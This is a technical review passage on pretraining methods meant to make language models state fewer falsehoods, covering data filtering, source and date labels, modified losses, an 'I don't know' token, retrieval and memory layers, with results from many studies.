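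Filters for educational value have the same limitation. A clear lesson on a discredited medical theory may score higher than a hasty forum post that correctly rejects it. Such filters may still reduce falsehoods if carefully written pages are more often right, but they leave in the false claims that look most like reliable text, which might be hardest for a model to recognise as false.

Filtering for truth requires checking individual claims. The checker built for the medical study compared model responses with a database of biomedical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful responses, but about 19% of the responses it flagged were not harmful. If developers used a similar checker on a corpus where false claims were rarer than in this test, a larger share of its flags would be wrong. The checker also couldn't verify facts missing from its database, such as Morvik's birthplace.

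Direct evidence about removing misinformation from pretraining data is limited. The dose studies come closest, since their control models show what a perfect filter might achieve. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested filtering directly, but only for fine-tuning. It compared keeping claims supported by outside documents with keeping claims that a probe of the model's internal activations predicted to be true. Filtering with the probe produced more factual models. The probe relies on what the model has already learned, so it would be of little use early in pretraining.

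### Should developers keep some false text?

A model may need to know about a false claim to reject it when a user repeats it. Ferentinos and colleagues suggest keeping information about financial scams, with suitable context, while removing heavy repetition of the scams themselves. Their paper is an opinion piece rather than an experiment, but the dose studies also found repetition harmful.

In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on false claims paired with corrections, which made up 5% to 10% of the training tokens. Across four model families, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose by 12 percentage points and the models rejected misinformation 30 points more often, with little loss of other abilities. This result supports teaching models about false claims, but not leaving uncorrected ones in the corpus. It leaves open whether marking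 unreliable text during pretraining would work as well.

Tian and Rizoiu's experiments show that leaving false text out of later training may not undo its effects. After further training on text that didn't mention the target countries, the 1.5-billion-weight models gave the false capital on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. When trained on true statements instead, they ranked the right capital first in 98.8% of comparisons. These statements didn't mention the false capitals, so the models didn't need to see the error again to be corrected.

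Correction worked less well when the false statements had replaced the true ones than when they had appeared alongside them. After correction, the models trained on the replacements ranked the right capital first at least 96% of the time but picked it in only 11% of games. Models that received the same correction without the earlier false training picked it in 88% of games.

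## Can labels for source, date or quality teach a model what to trust?

A developer can label each document with its source and let the model learn which labels indicate reliable text, rather than deleting the unreliable text. Experiments give fairly good evidence that some labels make pretraining more efficient, but few of them tested whether a model trained with labels states fewer falsehoods.

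### The web domain as a label

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) introduced MeCo, the best-known method of metadata conditioning. In the paper's example, ordinary pretraining treats a web page joking that "Tim doesn't cook anymore" and a biography of Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, as the same kind of text. For the first 90% of training, MeCo puts a line with the site's domain before each document. The loss covers only the document's own tokens, so the model learns to use the label but not to write it.

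The model trains on plain text for the last 10% of training, because users don't normally put a web domain before a question, and a model trained only on labelled text does badly without the label. Gao and colleagues tested this with models of 1.6 billion weights trained on 160 billion tokens. A model with ordinary training averaged 55.7 on ten tests, while one trained with labels throughout averaged only 50.3 when the test questions had no label. Mixing the plain documents in throughout training raised the average to 56.4, and saving them for the end raised it to 56.7.

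The labels let the MeCo model match the average score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens while using a third less data. MeCo also improved models of other sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion weights, and worked on three web corpora, though the team trained only one model per condition.

On TruthfulQA, one of the ten tests, MeCo raised the score from 35.2 to 38.5. With 817 questions, a difference of that size could be due to chance, and ordinary training on more text raised the score to 37.8. MeCo raised the MMLU score by only 0.2. In all ten tests the model chooses from listed answers, so none of them measures how often it makes up an answer.

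A label in the prompt can also steer a trained model. On a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, with no solved examples in the prompt, the MeCo model scored 54.7 without a label. It scored 60.9 when the prompt started with the domain of a trivia website and 53.6 when it started with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Starting with Wikipedia's domain made the model's open-ended text less toxic, but Gao and colleagues didn't check whether it was more accurate. If the model never stored Edda Morvik's birthplace, a reliable domain can't supply it and might only make an invented one sound more like an encyclopedia entry.

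The labels don't need to mean anything. When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with a random string, the average score stayed at 56.7, so it seems to be enough that documents from the same site share a label. They suggest that the model may learn to prioritise text from useful sites, or may just organise the corpus better without learning which sites are good. In the second case, the gain has nothing to do with trust.

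### Which labels speed up learning

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, May 2025) compared several kinds of label in models with 1.5 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Full web addresses helped, but coarse labels for quality or topic did not. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, November 2025) tried finer labels in the same setup. The coarse quality label had three levels, and the fine one was at least ten times as precise. The coarse topic labels came from a fixed list of 576 combinations of topic and format, while a language model wrote the fine ones freely.

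| Label before each document | Average of nine tests | MMLU | Tokens needed to match 100 billion without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 31.8 | 100 billion |
| Full web address | 47.7 | 32.5 | 60 billion |
| Quality, fine | 47.3 | 32.1 | 60 billion |
| Quality, coarse | 46.6 | 31.8 | no clear saving |
| Topic and format, fine | 47.3 | 32.6 | 80 billion |
| Topic and format, coarse | 46.7 | 32.1 | no clear saving |

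Despite the 40% saving, the final scores differ by a point at most. The benefit of web addresses also depended on the prompt. In the May paper, it was 1.1 points with five solved examples in the prompt and 0.2 points with none. The same paper did not reproduce MeCo's gain, possibly because the data, models and testing software differed. Combining a web address with a fine-grained quality score sped up only the early part of training, so the benefits of different labels don't add together either.

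None of the nine tests in these two papers measures truthfulness or hallucination, and MMLU scores of about 32 are not far above the 25 that guessing would give. In the May paper, GPT-4o rated the correctness of continuations of 50 prompts on health and history, but as part of a comparison of ways to apply a label while the model writes. Training loss is an even weaker guide, because the end of a web address often summarises the page and so makes the next words easier to predict, whether or not the model has learned anything more.

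### Why short questions may suffer

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues found in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) that labels can do harm. They trained models on strings of symbols from artificial grammars. Each grammar had five levels of rules with two options per level, giving 32 combinations. Half the training strings began with labels that gave the options for some or all levels, and the other half began with blanks. The researchers then gave each model the start of an unlabelled string and checked whether its completion was grammatical.

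| Symbols in the prompt | Trained without labels | Labels for three levels | Labels for all five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 83% |

Their explanation splits the prediction into two steps. When the label is missing, the model has to work out which labels are plausible and then predict the text for each of them:

P(text | prompt) = Σ P(label | prompt) · P(text | prompt, label)

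Labelled training makes the second factor easier to learn but gives the model less practice at the first, because the label is usually provided. A long prompt contains enough clues to make up for this. With five symbols, a probe of the models trained on labels for three or five levels identified the grammar no better than chance.

Factual questions tend to be short, and one like "Where was Edda Morvik born?" gives little indication of whether the answer belongs in an encyclopedia or a novel. Web-address labels gave weak results when the model saw no solved examples, which fits this explanation, although there the labels merely failed to help. MeCo's final stage on plain text may give the model the missing practice, but Higuchi and colleagues mixed labelled and unlabelled strings throughout and didn't test such a stage. They also didn't test factual accuracy, since grammatical strings are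 neither true nor false.

### Keeping junk from crowding out facts

Labels had a much larger effect on stored facts in Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.3. One-eighth of the training tokens came from biographies of a limited group of invented people, each seen 100 times. The rest came from "junk" biographies, drawn from a pool of 100 million other people. Most of these people never appeared, and few appeared twice, so the model could learn almost nothing about them.

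The junk cut what the model stored about the useful group by up to a factor of 20, compared with a run without junk in which the model saw those people equally often. More training helped, but after 300 exposures the model still stored only a third as much as the junk-free run had stored after 100, and after 1,000 it was still slightly behind. Junk about only 1,000 people, repeated many times, did no harm. The damage therefore came from the large number of facts that appeared only once, rather than from the amount of extra text.

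Allen-Zhu and Li then put one special token before every useful biography. The loss in stored knowledge shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2 after 100 exposures, and disappeared after 300. The training data didn't explain the token. The two kinds of biography otherwise look alike, so the token probably let the model learn which names were worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li expect web domains to have the same effect in a real corpus.

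This experiment provides evidence about what a model stores rather than what it trusts. The junk biographies contradicted nothing, and the others were useful because they were repeated. By that standard, the museum's page about Morvik is also junk because it appears only once. A domain label could even make the model less likely to store facts about her if the rest of the museum's site doesn't help predict other text. The experiment also didn't count false answers, so it can't show how the model responds when asked about someone it hasn't stored.

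### Learning which statements to believe

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing trust in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion weights in two stages on facts about 4,000 famous people, replacing each person's name with a random alias.

In the first stage, the model trained on "definitions" and on questions with answers. Each definition was a tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is the tag. One tag marked definitions that agreed with the answers, so the answer to a question about what xyz did was "Queen". Another tag marked definitions that the answers contradicted. Both tags were random strings, so the model had no initial basis for treating them differently.

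In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, with no questions about them. When it was then asked about those aliases without any tag, it used definitions that had carried the reliable tag more often than those that had carried the unreliable one. The difference was small but held up over 20 runs. The arithmetic experiment by Joshi and colleagues tested what a model predicts a given source will write. In this experiment, the tag affected how much of a new statement carried over into the model's ordinary answers.

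It is uncertain how far this extends to pretraining. When the researchers asked the model directly which name an alias stood for, it did even better with definitions carrying a third tag it had never seen before than with those carrying the reliable tag. They can't explain this, but the model may have mainly learned to discount the unreliable tag. The effect appeared only in models with at least a billion weights, weakened as batches grew, and was faint in a small model trained from scratch on a number game. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call their datasets toys and leave real training data to future work.

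They found a partial mechanism. After the first stage, learning a definition with the reliable tag changed the model's weights in a direction more similar to the changes from learning the matching questions. Learning such a definition would therefore also improve the answers. The cause of this alignment is unclear.

### Labelling the subject of each sentence

Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, measured invented details directly. Their label names the subject of the text rather than its source. Cutting documents into pieces for training can separate a fact from its subject, as rewriting can. To prevent this, the team put the Wikipedia article's title before every sentence and continued training a 1.3-billion-weight model on the result.

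The model then continued a set of prompts, and a program checked whether each name, place and date in the continuations appeared in the matching Wikipedia article. The error rate is the share that did not appear there.

| Further training | Error rate | Texts that Wikipedia supports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 2.9% |
| Wikipedia, no titles | 52.5% | 2.8% |
| Wikipedia, title before each sentence | 34.4% | 4.2% |

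More Wikipedia text on its own made no difference, while the titles removed about a third of the errors. However, a text can mention the right people and places and still connect them wrongly. The results in the last column barely changed. They come from a stricter test, in which a second model judged whether sentences from the article imply what the text states. When Lee and colleagues made the model's choice of words less random, the titles still cut the error rate from 42.1% to 27.6%, but the share of supported texts fell from 10.1% to 8.7%.

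The error rate correlated fairly well with one researcher's own fact-checking of 200 texts (−0.77), but the correlation weakened to −0.46 against a majority vote that included two paid annotators. Because Wikipedia supplied both the training text and the answers, some of the gain may not carry over to subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover.

### Dates for facts that change

Some of a model's false answers were true when its sources were written. Suppose 40 old pages name a museum's former director and five recent pages name her successor. Without dates, a model can't tell an outdated statement from a false one, and the larger number of old pages favors the former director. Putting a date before each training document lets the model link each director to a period, and a date in the prompt can then help it give the right name.

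Dhingra and colleagues (2022) trained time-aware models on text labelled with time stamps, according to Gao and colleagues. *Beyond URLs*, by Fan and colleagues, describes two later approaches. Zhao and colleagues (2024) used time stamps to align an already pretrained model to a chosen year. Faro and colleagues (2025) pretrained separate expert models on text from different periods and sent each question to experts based on its date, which improved awareness of time without hurting other abilities.

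Date labels help only with outdated facts. Morvik's birthplace doesn't change, so dating a page that has it wrong doesn't correct the error. A model also has no information about a director appointed after its last training document, and it may well give the latest name in its training data. The labels can also mislead, because the date a crawler fetched a page may be years after someone wrote it.

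### Making a model name its sources

A label placed after the document can't help the model predict the text, but if the loss includes the label, the model learns to predict it from the text. Fan and colleagues found in *Beyond URLs* that this can also speed up training. Fine-grained topic labels gave the same average, 47.3, at the end of the document as at the beginning.

In source-aware training, Khalifa and colleagues (2024) appended an identifier to each document in a light training stage after pretraining, so that the model could cite from memory the documents behind its answers. This account relies on the summaries in *Beyond URLs* and by Gao and colleagues.

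A citation is useful even if it doesn't make the model more accurate, because it lets a reader check the claim. But a source's identifier is itself an arbitrary fact, so a model may recall it wrongly or make one up. Even a correct citation can point to a source that is wrong. If the museum's page wrongly gives Bergen, citing the page only shows the reader where the mistake came from.

### Who assigns the labels, and what if they are wrong?

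Most corpora already record each page's web domain, and nobody has to judge a page to label it this way. But every page on a site gets the same label, whether it was written carefully or carelessly.

Someone or something has to judge the text before it can be given a quality label. For the scores in *Beyond URLs*, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights rated 410,000 web pages from 0 to 5, and a small program learned to imitate its ratings. The ratings measure educational value, not accuracy, so a finer scale makes the labels more precise but no better as a guide to what is true. Generating labels can also take a lot of computing. Gao and colleagues needed about 1,500 GPU hours to have a model write topic labels, roughly as much as they needed to pretrain their 1.6-billion-weight model.

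Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by putting the reliable tag on some definitions that the training answers contradicted, and the unreliable tag on some that the answers confirmed. When the tags were right only half the time, they had no effect, and the model made more use of definitions that agreed with the answers. When the tags were right 95% of the time, they mattered more than agreement, and the model made more use of contradicted definitions tagged reliable than of confirmed definitions tagged unreliable.

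A label that is nearly always right can therefore outweigh direct evidence in the few cases where it is wrong. If the museum's otherwise accurate site wrongly gives Bergen, and an error-filled blog correctly gives Tromsø, labels could make the model more likely to answer "Bergen".

Source labels would also make respected sites more attractive to anyone who wants to plant a falsehood, since an edit to an open encyclopedia would carry the encyclopedia's label. With MeCo, an outsider might not need access to the site, because the label is an ordinary line of text that could be forged at the start of another page. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi enclosed their labels in reserved tokens, which a developer can keep out of web text.

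## Can the pretraining objective itself discourage false statements?

A label changes the text a model trains on, but the model still learns by predicting the next token. The usual loss gives a fact, such as a person's birthplace, no more weight than any other word. Researchers have therefore tried changing the loss. Some of these changes reduce false answers, though most tests apply them to models that have already finished pretraining.

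### Why the usual loss does not single out facts

Suppose the museum's page about Edda Morvik is 100 tokens long and one of them is "Tromsø". If the model raises the probability of that token from 1% to 50%, the page's total loss falls by 3.9. The loss would fall by the same amount if the model made each of the other 99 tokens about 4% more probable, for example by learning the museum's style. The loss also doesn't distinguish false alternatives from true ones. If the model gives "Tromsø" a probability of 1%, the loss on that token is the same whether the most probable token is "Bergen", which would be false, or "northern", as in "northern Norway", which would be true.

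A model with a lower loss can be less accurate. Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, gave models Wikipedia passages with the true next sentence and three similar but false ones. A model passed if it gave the true sentence the highest average log-probability per token. Models with a lower loss usually did better, but GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, did worse than OPT with 66 billion despite having a lower loss on Wikipedia. People who checked text written by the two models also found OPT's more factual.

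The simplest remedy is to give factual words more weight in the loss. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (2025) describes a loss with a separate weight for each token, where the ordinary loss sets every weight to 1. Doubling a token's weight is the same as counting it twice in the loss, so the weights work like a mixing ratio for single words. In *Unsupervised Improvement of Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2023), researchers pretrained a model to fill in hidden words, hiding the most informative words more often and penalising mistakes on them more heavily. *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* (2024) describes a similar loss with extra weight on names, but only for fine-tuning.

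Lee and colleagues put the article's title before every Wikipedia sentence and replaced the usual objective with a sentence-completion task. Together with a less random way of choosing words, these changes cut the share of unsupported names, places and dates from 33.3% to 14.5% in a model with 530 billion weights. The new objective may explain only a small part of that drop, because always choosing the most probable token cut the share to 20.9% without further training, though it made the text very repetitive.

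Extra weight in the pretraining loss may help a model learn names, but it reinforces a wrong birthplace as much as a right one. It also does not train the model to decline questions about people the corpus never mentions.

### Rewarding true continuations

Next-token training never scores what the model itself would write. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, describe a method from Meta that does, which they call self-improving pretraining:

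1. A program splits a document into a prefix and a suffix, which is the next 128 tokens.
2. The model writes 16 continuations of the prefix.
3. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, compares each continuation with the original suffix. It gives 1 point for no hallucination, half a point for a possible one and none for a definite one. It also compares the continuations with one another for quality, and the two scores are added.
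4. The best and worst continuations form a pair for direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one.

The team applied this to an already pretrained Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion weights, for 2,000 steps on filtered web text.

| Test | Starting model | Ordinary continued pretraining | Self-improving pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
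| Continuations of web text | 36.6 | 35.4 | 63.5 |
| FActScore prompts, pairwise | 50.0 | 48.9 | 69.3 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 50.0 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
| HaluEval, questions | 50.1 | 51.4 | 58.5 |
| HaluEval, summaries | 50.0 | 61.5 | 84.7 |
| TruthfulQA, one right option | 22.4 | 21.5 | 27.7 |
| TruthfulQA, several right options | 35.9 | 35.5 | 42.5 |
| Weighted average | 42.3 | 44.0 | 57.6 |

The average can't be read as the share of statements that are true, because some scores measure something else. The FActScore row, for example, comes from comparing pairs of texts, with the starting model set at 50. GPT-OSS-120B supplied the rewards in training and also scored every test except TruthfulQA, so the trained model may partly have learned that judge's preferences. The TruthfulQA gains don't depend on the judge, but they are smaller and concern common misconceptions. None of these tests focuses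 on rare facts.

The method is also poorly suited to teaching rare facts. In the factuality run, the model learned only from its own continuations, and the judge used the original suffix as a reference. If each continuation has a 1% chance of naming Tromsø, the chance that at least one of the 16 names it is only 15%. When none does, the judge can penalise continuations that name Bergen but has no correct answer to reward.

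Under the judge's instructions, the original suffix counts as accurate, so if the page wrongly gives Bergen, a continuation with the same error can get full points. A vague continuation can also get full points, as with FActScore, although the quality score may discourage vagueness.

Tan and colleagues also trained models from scratch, but they optimised and tested these for safety rather than factuality. The average safety score was 85.2 with ordinary pretraining and 97.5 with their method. This is weak evidence about factuality, because optimising for one did not improve the other in the continued-pretraining experiments. Early in training, the judge more often chose the original suffix or another model's rewrite of it, since the model's own text was still poor. A developer using the method from the start would therefore have to rely on original or rewritten text at first.

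### Pushing down confident wrong answers

*PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) focuses on interference between common and rare facts. Its method first lowers the probability of the common wrong answer, then trains the model on the right one.

To find the wrong answers, they use beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial answers at once and returns a ranked list of complete ones. For each type of question, such as birthplaces, they collect the 20 answers the model gives most often. They then pair each question's true answer with five wrong ones drawn at random from that pool. The loss for each pair is

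loss = −log σ(β · [log(p(true)/p₀(true)) − log(p(false)/p₀(false))]) + λ · next-token loss

where p is the probability from the model in training, p₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, and σ is the logistic function. β controls the strength of the preference and λ the weight of ordinary training on the true answer.

The first term is DPO, and on its own it made the model worse. If the true answer starts with a tiny probability, DPO can lower the loss by pushing the false answer down without raising the true one. These are the results on PopQA for Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights:

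| Further training | Correct answers | Correct answer among the top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.05% | 31.60% |
| DPO only | 9.67% | 18.06% |
| Next-token loss only | 29.97% | 60.36% |
| Both (PretrainRL) | 37.69% | 66.39% |

The choice of wrong answers matters. When Liu and colleagues picked them by popularity in the dataset instead of from the model's own output, accuracy was 24.75%, lower than when they used none. PretrainRL worked better in larger models, raising Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 19.41% to 63.44%.

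However, Liu and colleagues tested the models on the same questions used to train them. They repeated the roughly 13,000 PopQA questions three times in training and describe no held-out questions. Even so, the 4-billion-weight model missed 62% of the questions. The result is evidence that lowering the probability of wrong answers during training helps a model learn a given list of facts, but not that the model makes up fewer answers about anything outside the list.

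The comparison with ordinary training may also overstate the method's benefit. Next-token training on the same questions lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 23.66% to 13.40%, which is surprising because the training text contains the answers. All methods used the same training settings, which may have been poorly suited to next-token training.

Liu and colleagues measured accuracy and the rank and probability of the correct answer, but they didn't count false answers separately from refusals. If Qwen3-4B always attempted an answer, its false answers fell from about 87% of questions to 62%. They also didn't test for side effects on related facts. Oslo may be a common wrong answer for Morvik, but it is the right one for many other people, and making it less likely could cause new errors about people who aren't on the training list. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the model's score fell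 from 71.8 to 66.1, although its MMLU score barely changed.

Despite its name, PretrainRL starts from finished base models. It also raised the accuracy of a post-trained version of Qwen3-4B from 10.70% to 33.21%. The gains therefore don't depend on intervening during pretraining, though they were somewhat larger in the base model.

### A token for "I don't know"

PretrainRL needs a list of true answers, so it can't help with a fact that nobody has supplied. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, instead trained models to express doubt. They added a new token that means "I don't know" to the vocabulary and continued pretraining on ordinary text. When the model's most probable next token is wrong, the loss moves part of the target from the true token to the new one. The share it moves is

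u = ½ · (1 − p(true token) / p(most probable token))

Suppose the model gives Oslo 20% and Tromsø 1%. Then u is 0.475, and the training target becomes 52.5% Tromsø and 47.5% "I don't know". The factor of ½ ensures that the new token never gets a larger share of the target than the true one. If Tromsø is already the most probable token, u is zero, and an extra penalty discourages the model from giving the new token any probability. Without these two safeguards, training collapsed and the model put most of its probability on "I don't know" everywhere.

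This loss deliberately departs from the training text, where writers seldom admit ignorance, and it needs no labels for what the model knows.

The researchers trained Mistral 7B this way on 1 billion tokens. They rephrased quiz questions as sentences to complete and compared the trained model with a simpler method, which accepts the original model's answer only if its first token is probable enough. The table gives results per 100 questions, calculated from the reported precision and recall.

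| Test | Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Original model | 35.5 | 64.5 | 0 |
| PopQA | Confidence threshold | 20.6 | 11.3 | 68.1 |
| PopQA | "I don't know" token | 20.5 | 5.7 | 73.8 |
| TriviaQA | Original model | 52.0 | 48.0 | 0 |
| TriviaQA | Confidence threshold | 41.1 | 17.3 | 41.6 |
| TriviaQA | "I don't know" token | 52.0 | 19.7 | 28.3 |

On PopQA, the token removed about four false answers for every correct one it lost. On TriviaQA, a set of general quiz questions, it removed more than half of the false answers without losing any correct ones. Ordinary training on the same text changed almost nothing, so the gain comes from the new loss. But most of the reduction is possible without any training. On PopQA, the threshold removed 53 of the 64.5 false answers, compared with 59 for the token, and lost as many correct answers as the token did.

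Liu and colleagues object that declining only conceals hallucination and that a model may decline too readily. The PopQA result partly supports the second objection, since 15 of the 35.5 correct answers were lost. The first objection is weaker because, if no document mentions Morvik, there is nothing to conceal and declining is the best available answer.

The token is less useful for longer text. The loss applies to every word, even where several words would be equally good, so a model can learn to signal doubt about style as well as facts. When Cohen and colleagues tested summarization, they had to ignore the token because the model was likely to produce it somewhere in a long passage. They suggest applying the loss only to words such as names. The method also failed in the two smallest models they tried, with 70 million and 160 million weights, where training became unstable. They did not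 try the method from the start of pretraining.

A later project with the same lead author did train models from scratch, but at the expense of most factual recall. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026) replaced names in the training text with placeholders, so the model could learn grammar and reasoning but few facts about particular people or places. Without documents to consult, its answers were close to random. With Wikipedia search results, a model with 1.7 billion weights answered 44.9% of one question set correctly and declined to answer 19%, compared with 35.7% and 11% for a model trained on the original text. The team fine-tuned both models on each test, and the largest training runs used only 20 billion tokens.

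*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) applies the idea to fine-tuning. Its method trains a model to decline to answer, using the model's own token probabilities instead of labels. In six models of up to 8 billion weights, this worked about as well as training with labelled data. Its main weakness is facts that the model gets wrong with high confidence. The "I don't know" loss can at least detect such errors during training, because it compares each prediction with the real text.

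### What the changes cost to run

Weighted losses and the "I don't know" token add little computation to each training step, because they reuse probabilities that the model calculates anyway. PretrainRL adds more, because it has to generate wrong answers and process a true and a false answer for every pair. Liu and colleagues ran it on eight GPUs, but their training set was a short list of questions rather than a web corpus. To use the method on web text, a developer would first have to extract the facts and turn them into questions.

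Self-improving pretraining takes far more compute. Tan and colleagues used 64 GPUs for their 2,000 steps. For every 128-token suffix, the model generates 2,048 tokens, and the judge makes 16 factuality judgements and up to 120 quality comparisons. The model would have to generate about 94 trillion tokens if the method were applied to all of Olmo 3's first stage, which has up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Using it only for a 100-billion-token annealing stage would reduce that to 1.6 trillion. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the method is slower than ordinary pretraining, but argue that it may be worthwhile when developers run out of new text.

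## Can a model be built to look facts up instead of storing them in its weights?

Changing the loss still leaves facts in the same weights as grammar and reasoning. Some researchers try to separate facts from these skills during pretraining. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a sentence about Napoleon's birth. Knowing that a person is born on some date in some place helps a model predict many other sentences, while knowing Napoleon's exact birth date and town helps with almost none. An ordinary model has to fit both kinds of information into weights with limited capacity. Alternatively, a model can fetch text while predicting, use a small part of a large added store of weights at a time, or query a database.

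### Fetching text during pretraining

*REALM* (2020) trained a language model together with a retriever, a component that picks documents from a collection such as Wikipedia. *Knowledge Graph Based Synthetic Corpus Generation for Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model Pre-training* (2020) describes the procedure. A program hides a word, date or name in a sentence, and the model predicts the hidden part from the rest of the sentence and the retrieved documents. If a museum's page makes the model give a higher probability to the hidden word "Tromsø" in a sentence about Edda Morvik, training makes the retriever more likely to pick that page for similar sentences. Nobody has to label which page supports which sentence, but the retriever must search millions of documents at every training step.

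RETRO avoids this computation by using a retriever that doesn't change during training. In *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) cut each training text of 2,048 tokens into 32 chunks. An existing model, BERT, turns every chunk into a vector, and a search program finds the database chunks with the closest vectors. Each result contains the matching chunk and the 64 tokens that follow it in its document. The researchers could compute the matches before training. They excluded matches from the same document so that the model couldn't copy the answer.

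The model then uses the retrieved text to help predict the next chunk. At certain layers, it compares the current position with every retrieved token, gives better matches more weight, and adds the weighted information to its calculation. With a database of 2 trillion tokens, RETRO predicted text from the Pile about as well as GPT-3 while using one twenty-fifth of the parameters.

This result concerns text prediction rather than false statements, and Borgeaud and colleagues found that some of the gain came from copying retrieved text. RETRO also predicted text nearly as well as an ordinary model when they switched retrieval off, so its weights had probably stored many facts anyway. This makes sense because it was still trained to predict every token.

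Retrieval reduces the capacity a model needs for storing facts, and a developer can update the database without retraining the model. But if a user asks about the Norwegian botanist Edda Morvik, the closest chunk may concern another Norwegian botanist, or the database may contain nothing about Morvik. RETRO also provides no retrieved text for the first 64 tokens, so it would answer a short question such as "Where was Edda Morvik born?" from its weights unless a developer adapts the input.

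### Memory layers

A memory layer keeps facts in trained weights but uses only a few of them for each token. Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, replaced up to three of a model's feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately, with a shared table of keys and values. Both are vectors that the model learns in training. For a query vector q, which the model computes from the text so far, the lookup is

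I = the k keys with the highest scores Kᵢ · q

s = softmax of those k scores

y = Σ sᵢ · Vᵢ, summed over I

The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output y is a weighted average of the k chosen values.

Comparing a query with millions of keys would be slow, so Berges and colleagues use product keys, a method from *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) that builds every key from two halves. Suppose there are three first halves and three second halves, which combine into nine keys. The first half of the query scores 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 against the first halves, and the second half scores 1.0, 0.8 and −2.0 against the second halves. To find the best two keys, the program keeps the top two scores from each list and adds them in every combination, which gives 3.0, 2.8, 1.5 and 1.3. Applying a softmax to the top two sums, 3.0 and 2.8, makes the output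 55% of the first key's value and 45% of the second's.

The saving is small with nine keys but large with 1,048,576, where the program compares the query with 2,048 half-keys instead of every full key. In the 2019 experiments, a model with about a million memory slots processed 35,700 words per second with product keys and 1,200 without them.

Berges and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion base weights on 1 trillion tokens. They compared models with memory layers to a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, and a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only some of its feed-forward blocks for each token. The first four models in the table use nearly the same compute per token.

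| Model | Total weights | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.3 billion | 7.8 | 32.6 |
| Mixture of experts | 3.5 billion | 8.1 | 31.5 |
| Memory layers, 1 million values | 3.4 billion | 13.7 | 42.9 |
| Memory layers, 64 million values | 139 billion | 20.8 | 62.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, with 10 times the training compute | 7 billion | 25.1 | 64.0 |

Memory layers clearly increased recall at a given amount of compute. The gain was smaller with an 8-billion-weight base model, where adding 64 billion memory weights raised the TriviaQA score from 63.6 to 68.2 after training on 1 trillion tokens. The TriviaQA score gives partial credit for overlapping words. Natural Questions consists of real search queries, and its score is the percentage of exact answers.

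These results address the shortage of capacity, but they don't show what happens when a fact is missing. The basic lookup always returns k values, whose weights add up to 1 however poor the match. If the memory holds nothing about Morvik, the closest keys may belong to people with similar names or professions, and their values could make a wrong city more probable. Berges and colleagues tested only short answers and didn't report refusals. They hope memory layers will reduce hallucinations but present this as a goal for future work.

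### Separate weights for separate topics

Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025) tried to reduce interference by giving each topic its own weights. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, they sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 clusters by meaning, then kept splitting each cluster into 16 smaller ones until they had four levels. Each cluster at the levels they use has its own block of weights. When the model processes a document or question, a program finds the matching clusters and attaches their blocks to the feed-forward layers of a small "anchor" model.

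In one version, the anchor has 160 million weights and uses 18 million more from a bank of 4.6 billion. During training, every document can change the anchor, but only documents on a topic can change that topic's block, so text about football can't overwrite what the botany block has stored.

The researchers averaged scores over seven tests of specific knowledge, including TriviaQA and several multiple-choice tests. The 160-million-weight model scored 34.1% before they added the memory and 40.3% after further training with it. When one fixed block of the same size replaced the fetched blocks, the trained model scored 35.7%, so most of the gain came from choosing weights by topic. An ordinary model with 410 million weights scored 41.1% after training on 2.2 trillion tokens, compared with 45.9% for one that trained on the same number of tokens but used memories for the second half.

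The largest gain was on rare facts. When asked for the atomic numbers of the roughly 24 elements that appear least often in the corpus, a model with 1.4 billion weights was right 17% of the time without memories and 83% with them. The version with memories had trained on twice as many tokens, which may account for part of the difference.

Clustering protects a fact from unrelated text but puts it in the same block as the facts most likely to overshadow it. A page about Morvik would probably share a block with pages about other Norwegian botanists. The smallest clusters in the 4.6-billion-weight bank contain about 780,000 documents on average, so the same weights must still store facts about many similar people.

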